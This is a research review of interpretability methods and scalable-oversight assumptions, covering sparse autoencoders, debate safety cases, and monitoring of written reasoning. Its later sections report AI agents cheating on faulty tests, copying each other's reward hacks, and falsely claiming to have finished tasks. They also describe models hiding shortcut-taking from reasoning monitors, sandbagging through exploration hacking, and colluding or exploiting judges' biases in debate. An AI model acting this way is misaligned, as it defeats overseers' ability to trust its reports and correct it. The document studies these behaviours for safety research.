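Harmful intent might just be a bad task for autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected features to help most when the training data was poor. So they trained probes on as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half the labels. They also changed the test data for eight datasets, for instance by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

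With so many autoencoders to try, some would beat the baselines by luck. The researchers therefore picked the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, then tested it on new data. They did this first with five kinds of baseline, then again with autoencoder probes added. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding the probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. With scarce or unbalanced data, autoencoder probes were picked for up to 40 datasets, again without a meaningful average gain.

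Validation results don't reliably predict test performance when labels are wrong or the test data differs from the training data, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, in those conditions. The autoencoder probe had no advantage when labels were wrong and often did worse when the test data differed. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

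An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak baseline could create such an advantage. When they let autoencoder probes use every token of a prompt instead of only the last, the probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When the baselines could also use every token, that share fell to 8.7%.

The most favorable result for autoencoders came from a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One autoencoder feature was often active on ungrammatical sentences that had been labeled grammatical. When three language models were used to label 1,000 of the sentences by vote, the result differed from the original label for a quarter of them. Logistic regression also revealed such errors, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences,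 perhaps because the autoencoder had never been trained on the faulty labels.

### Steering a model's answers

Researchers also use features to steer a model by changing its activations while it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering at two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer. The model had to follow an instruction while working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

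Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects the concepts in text. They gave the methods that need training examples 144 per concept. The difference in means is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
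| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer. Autoencoders steered better than linear probes, so a direction that detects a concept well isn't necessarily good for controlling it. Many features also seem to have had poor descriptions, because choosing a feature with the help of examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Even that is hardly better than the 0.914 scored by a classifier that only counts words.

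The descriptions came from an automated process, and Wu and colleagues accepted that its limitations explained at least part of the poor result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labeled features by matching them with the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the strength of each feature separately. Steering with these features worked about as well on several of the sites as LoRA had in the earlier study, but prompting was still better.

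Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call this only a partial rebuttal. The LoRA score came from a different set of concepts, and prompting also did better with the new labels, which may have been easier for the model to understand. The researchers had also selected the features that fit their labels best. Their results show that some features steer much better than a random sample would suggest, but someone who needs to control a particular concept may not find a good feature for it.

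### The dispute over fair tasks

Sam Marks, a winner of the ELK prize, objected to the conclusions Smith and colleagues drew from probing in an exchange below their post. He argued that even an autoencoder that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce probes that generalize better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. If they don't, that is a limitation of interpretability in general, in a setting where there was little reason to expect it to help.

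Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent. A narrow loss would have been acceptable, but the large gap implied that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

Marks is right that a sparse autoencoder's features aren't shown to be unreal when it loses to a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that even a model's true features might give probes only a small advantage. Winning wouldn't show that the features are real either, since a feature can be useful and still have gaps. But Marks's objection doesn't explain why the reconstructions lost information about harmful intent, which is a defect of those autoencoders regardless of how well probes with few features should perform.

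The comparisons also provide little evidence about what a better method could achieve. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. Progress might also come from a simpler method. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes recent work by the company Goodfire, which argues that ordinary neurons are more interpretable than researchers had assumed. In one type of model, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%.

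A more serious difficulty is that these comparisons tend to use tasks where linear probes work. Probes need labeled examples and autoencoders don't, which was the main argument that autoencoders would scale. But researchers need correct answers to score a comparison, so they tend to choose tasks that have labels. Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable where nobody can collect examples that isolate the behavior being studied. One of the cases he gives is essentially the problem of telling ELK's direct translator from its human simulator.

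Researchers can imitate this situation by withholding labels. Marks and others had used autoencoder features to stop a biography classifier from relying on gender, without examples that separated gender from what the classifier was supposed to learn. But deleting gendered words from the biographies turned out to work well too. Marks became less confident that the autoencoder technique would succeed on harder cases, but still thought that almost no other method would work where deleting words wasn't enough. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

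### Searching for unknown concepts

Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, defended autoencoders as a way to discover things nobody had thought to look for, whereas a linear probe can find only the concept its labels describe. Nanda agreed that discovery was still promising, but noted that researchers had originally hoped for much more, a clear and ideally complete list of a model's concepts. By December 2025 Nanda considered autoencoders "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, though simple methods beat them at detecting or changing a known concept.

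One way to test discovery is an auditing exercise, in which teams search a model for an objective that other researchers have planted in it. In an exercise that Marks helped run, autoencoders at first seemed to be the best tool. But semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, later proved to be a good baseline, and Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realized. Semantic search requires access to the training data, however, so it wouldn't help an outsider who has only the finished model.

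Something similar happened with a discovery about a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that an autoencoder feature for punctuation could often tell AI-written text from human text, because the AI texts in their collection were more likely to end with a period. They later found that logistic regression could have led them to the same discovery. When they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Autoencoders are still convenient for a first look at a model or dataset, because researchers can look through many features at once, often with descriptions already written. But so far there is little evidence that they lead to discoveries other methods would miss.

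### New priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

On December 1, 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to what they called pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on related tasks it can study today. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after two weeks whether an idea has led to anything useful.

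Nanda's favorite example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in tests, but it had recognized that they were tests. The researchers took the difference between its activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference made the model less likely to think it was being tested, so they could examine its behavior again. Nanda noted that ambitious reverse engineering had contributed nothing to this result.

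Critics thought the new approach would discourage the most important research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to foresee how a major breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also objects to judging interpretability by a chosen practical measure, since understanding may prove useful in ways nobody can specify beforehand. This is a good reason for some researchers to keep pursuing full understanding, but it would justify almost any ambitious program equally well, so it can't show that sparse autoencoders in particular deserve the investment.

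Anthropic continued to develop autoencoders after DeepMind changed course. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included a new version and called the method a valuable tool. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), however, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted its focus over the previous year. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studies that describe a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

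Lindsey's reasons had more to do with the need for results than with baselines. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people reading that reasoning may miss more of what the model is doing. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to find out why.

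In 2023, Anthropic described the next obstacle for sparse autoencoders as engineering rather than science. Three years later, Lindsey reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic has trained Claude to do this translation with a method it calls natural language autoencoders. The company now uses monitors based on tools of this kind on its deployed models, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

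## Assumptions that current proposals state but that remain largely untested

In most of the episodes so far, researchers discovered an assumption after others had built on it. A safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting, should state the assumptions beforehand. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for an AI trained through debate. They split the main claim into smaller claims until each rested on evidence, and next to the evidence they listed defeaters, or possible facts that would undermine it. Where they had no evidence, they left the evidence box empty.

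They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case along these lines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to this kind of work more generally. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers tend to write them to justify a system that already exists. The objection is weaker against a sketch of a safety case for a future system, because the gaps in the sketch show researchers what to work on.

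### The debate safety case, claim by claim

In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research and worries that it might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data center for about 12 hours, doing work that would take people one to two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data center. The argument that this setup is safe has four main claims.

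Debate assumes that training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could earn much more by changing strategy. Theory can show that such debaters exist, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved a result of this kind for stable arguments. Rewards that level off show that training has settled, but not necessarily at the right equilibrium. The evidence that training can find that equilibrium is weak, since it comes from a theorem about much simpler games. Guan and Hou's small models did not reach it. The assumption would be false if researchers found a strategy that earned either debater much more.

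Equilibrium must also imply honesty, which the sketch defines as giving correct answers. Developers can't check the answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that expands every argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. Developers would need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true. Proofs can support the first claim. For the second, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates on questions with known answers. The argument could fail if a debater uses a word in two senses, as in the iceberg debates. Cross-examination blocks this trick, but the sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which does not. The argument could also fail because researchers often can't give a step-by-step defense of their sense of which experiments are promising. The sketch includes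 a box for evidence that arguments are stable, but the box is empty.

The error rate must then stay low while the company uses the agent. To keep it low, developers submit every action to debate and keep retraining the agent on the results. This approach fails if the updates come too late, or if a single mistake can do serious harm.

Finally, the remaining errors must be too few to cause a disaster. Suppose the agent takes 500 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and effective sabotage takes 20. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 20 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But the 1% is an average across runs, so a model could behave perfectly in 99 runs and take 500 bad actions in the hundredth. Buhl and colleagues therefore require that the runs be isolated from one another. They acknowledge that copies of a model might still coordinate without communicating, because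 identical systems could arrive at the same plan.

The company also checks each paper in several debates and uses it only if it passes all of them. A false paper with a 10% chance of passing one debate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five independent ones, but the extra debates add no protection if the paper passes because of a bias that every judge shares.

### Human errors that an AI could exploit

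UK AISI describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones where human judgment is reliable. Random mistakes by judges largely average out during training, but systematic ones don't. For example, if people tend to find negatively worded claims improbable, Alice, the prover in prover-estimator debate, could word one subclaim negatively and others positively. If Bob, the estimator, gives honest probabilities, the judge contradicts him. If he predicts the judge's verdict instead, his probabilities become inconsistent, which earns Alice points.

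Buhl and colleagues give some reasons for optimism. Questions about AI research probably trigger fewer moral and emotional biases than most subjects. Developers can also give judges better tools or let debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong. Buhl and colleagues also think people may make fewer errors where errors would be severe.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to make the assumption exact by supposing that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but that nobody knows which ones. Irving then changes the rules of debate between Alice and Bob to allow for these errors. Bob chooses a rule that selects at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ, and he may replace the judge's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument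 that survives any such set of errors.

Choosing μ is difficult. Suppose people misjudge one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet. Debaters trained to win might steer most debates toward those questions, so a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee a low error rate in debates. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but not how often people answer them correctly.

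Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could sometimes produce better answers for comparison. Developers could also raise ε until debate stopped being useful, then lower it slightly. He admitted this "isn't amazing", since it sets ε at about the highest value at which debate is still useful, rather than at a value known to be safe.

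The available evidence is discouraging, because the sketch uses a simulated human judge in training and debaters have already learned to hack AI judges. Nobody has trained debaters against human judges long enough to find out how much they would exploit people's weaknesses.

### Whether training explores enough

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries. If the honest way to win a certain kind of debate comes up once in 10,000 attempts, a training run with 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including it. A capable model might also deliberately avoid a strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about.

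They consider this more manageable than detecting hidden goals. Developers would only have to show that a model earns nearly as much reward as it could, without defining scheming or identifying the model's goals. This helps only if the reward is accurate, because more exploration against an inaccurate reward mostly uncovers more ways to exploit it.

Nobody knows how to provide such a guarantee, and Buhl and colleagues say they know very little about how serious the problem is. They list several early ideas, one of which would use the kind of explanation that ARC hopes to produce. The failed attempt to train prover-estimator debate shows that models can miss good strategies even when they are not deliberately underperforming. Developers also check for deliberate underperformance in safety tests, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on it.

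### Copies that check one another

Debate, AI monitors and AI reviewers all use one model to check another, often a copy. Copies might fail at this by colluding, making the same mistakes, or picking up each other's bad behavior.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that models which are already misaligned could easily collude to deceive the judge. They propose starting with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, then rewarding each for beating the other, so that collusion never becomes worthwhile. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't include a model inclined to collude. The simulated judge could also collude with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether it is capable of such deception, but they aren't sure this will work for more capable judges.

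AI systems can make the same mistakes without intending to. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI systems doing research with the same weights, training and data will probably make more correlated mistakes than human researchers do. Agreement among ten copies may then be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence on how bad behavior spreads. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

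Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of each other's work. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when agents had no teammate's example, telling them in one sentence that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests raised the number who cheated from 4 to 30 out of 68.

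In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the record almost always labeled as rejected. The reviewer worked, but other agents still learned from the rejected work how to pass the test. Developers could fix this by hiding rejected work from other agents, which would be much easier than training a better reviewer.

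Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30% cheated after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The results vary between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another team's study, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

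Similar things have happened outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that fake proofs spread through a library the agents shared. tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers but had no tools to stop the cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it isn't yet clear how strongly agents influence each other in real incidents. Agents that found others' exploits may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

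None of this is direct evidence about debate, because Vaid's agents were teammates and gained nothing by exposing each other. But it weakens the case for having copies supervise each other without opposing incentives, and it suggests that testing a model alone reveals little about how it will behave in a group.

### Written reasoning under training pressure

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating. This works only if the reasoning keeps reflecting what the model does. There is good reason to expect this on hard tasks. A Google DeepMind study discussed in METR (2025) found that reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions alone, and that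 a weaker model can do this monitoring.

The same study then added the monitor to the training reward. This produced more capable and better aligned agents under light optimization, but under strong optimization, as Vaid recounts, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

Google later estimated the effect of training on the reasoning from a small run that was not part of any released model. In this run, the reward also depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report:

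| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning made the model mention them less. Even with that training, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts at the end, so monitoring had become much less reliable but not useless.

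The obvious lesson is never to train on the reasoning, but developers can do so without noticing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error in training Claude Mythos that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward. The error also affected two other models and went undetected for a long time.

Even following the rule may not be enough. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which penalizing only a model's final actions also taught it to conceal its cheating, and the concealment carried over to new tasks. The argument that models need to write out hard reasoning will also weaken if they get better at solving problems without doing so, as Lindsey reported of Claude Mythos 5.2.

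### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

All these experiments used tasks on which researchers could tell right answers from wrong ones. Developers mostly want oversight for other tasks, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear standard for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Human judgment is systematically wrong on others, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research includes many of these.

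Optimists point out that models trained heavily on mathematics and programming also give useful answers to less well-defined questions. This is real evidence, but it comes only from questions where people can judge whether the answers are useful.

This assumption is the hardest of the five to test. Researchers need correct answers to measure performance on an uncheckable task, but having those answers would make the task checkable. They can only test on checkable tasks that resemble the ones they care about, and judge how close the resemblance is.

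In the debate experiments, researchers hid a known answer from the judge. This shows whether a method works when the judge lacks the answer, but competition problems still have short solutions and errors that a critic can point to. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed using tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided nonspecialists and current models fail. Nonspecialists attempt these tasks with a model's help, and researchers check the results against what the specialists know. This gets closer to fuzzy questions, but researchers will run out of suitable tasks as models overtake the specialists.

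Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed, and found that the human overseers probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so such results may not hold for more capable models.

For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and a small judge, then using a more powerful judge to measure the results. A policy could fool both judges, as the refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b did. Running this design first on mathematics would be a useful check, because researchers could see how often the powerful judge is wrong. They would still have to assume that it does equally well on tasks without an answer key.

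Some evidence suggests that behavior gets worse as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and report that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. Newer models may do better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a lower rate of detected cheating on checkable tasks doesn't show how often models cheat when nobody can detect it.

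### What researchers can test on present models

Each assumption has a part that researchers can test now and a part that concerns only more capable models:

| Assumption | Testable now | Concerns more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' errors aren't exploitable | How often people misjudge the questions that trained debaters choose, when the answers are known | Errors on questions that no expert can answer |
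| Training explores enough | Whether models miss good strategies by chance | Whether a model can hold back without leaving evidence |
| Copies check each other reliably | Shared mistakes and copied cheating | Collusion that looks like honest disagreement |
| Reasoning stays informative | The effect of different training penalties | Whether models can plan serious harm without writing it down |
| Results carry over | Tasks with hidden answers or specialist judges | Tasks beyond every specialist |

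For the last column, developers can sometimes argue that a model isn't yet capable of the behavior in question. Buhl and colleagues do this when they assume that their slightly superhuman agent can't manipulate its own training process. This argument can be sound, but developers have to make it again for every new model, and it will eventually stop being true.

Buhl and colleagues also hope that developers can combine several independent arguments, so that the conclusion still holds if one is flawed. Suppose a developer has three arguments that a model is safe, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If all three depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing methods, including debate, have no good way of accounting for such connections.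 Working out how much the arguments have in common is itself a fuzzy task that people often get wrong.
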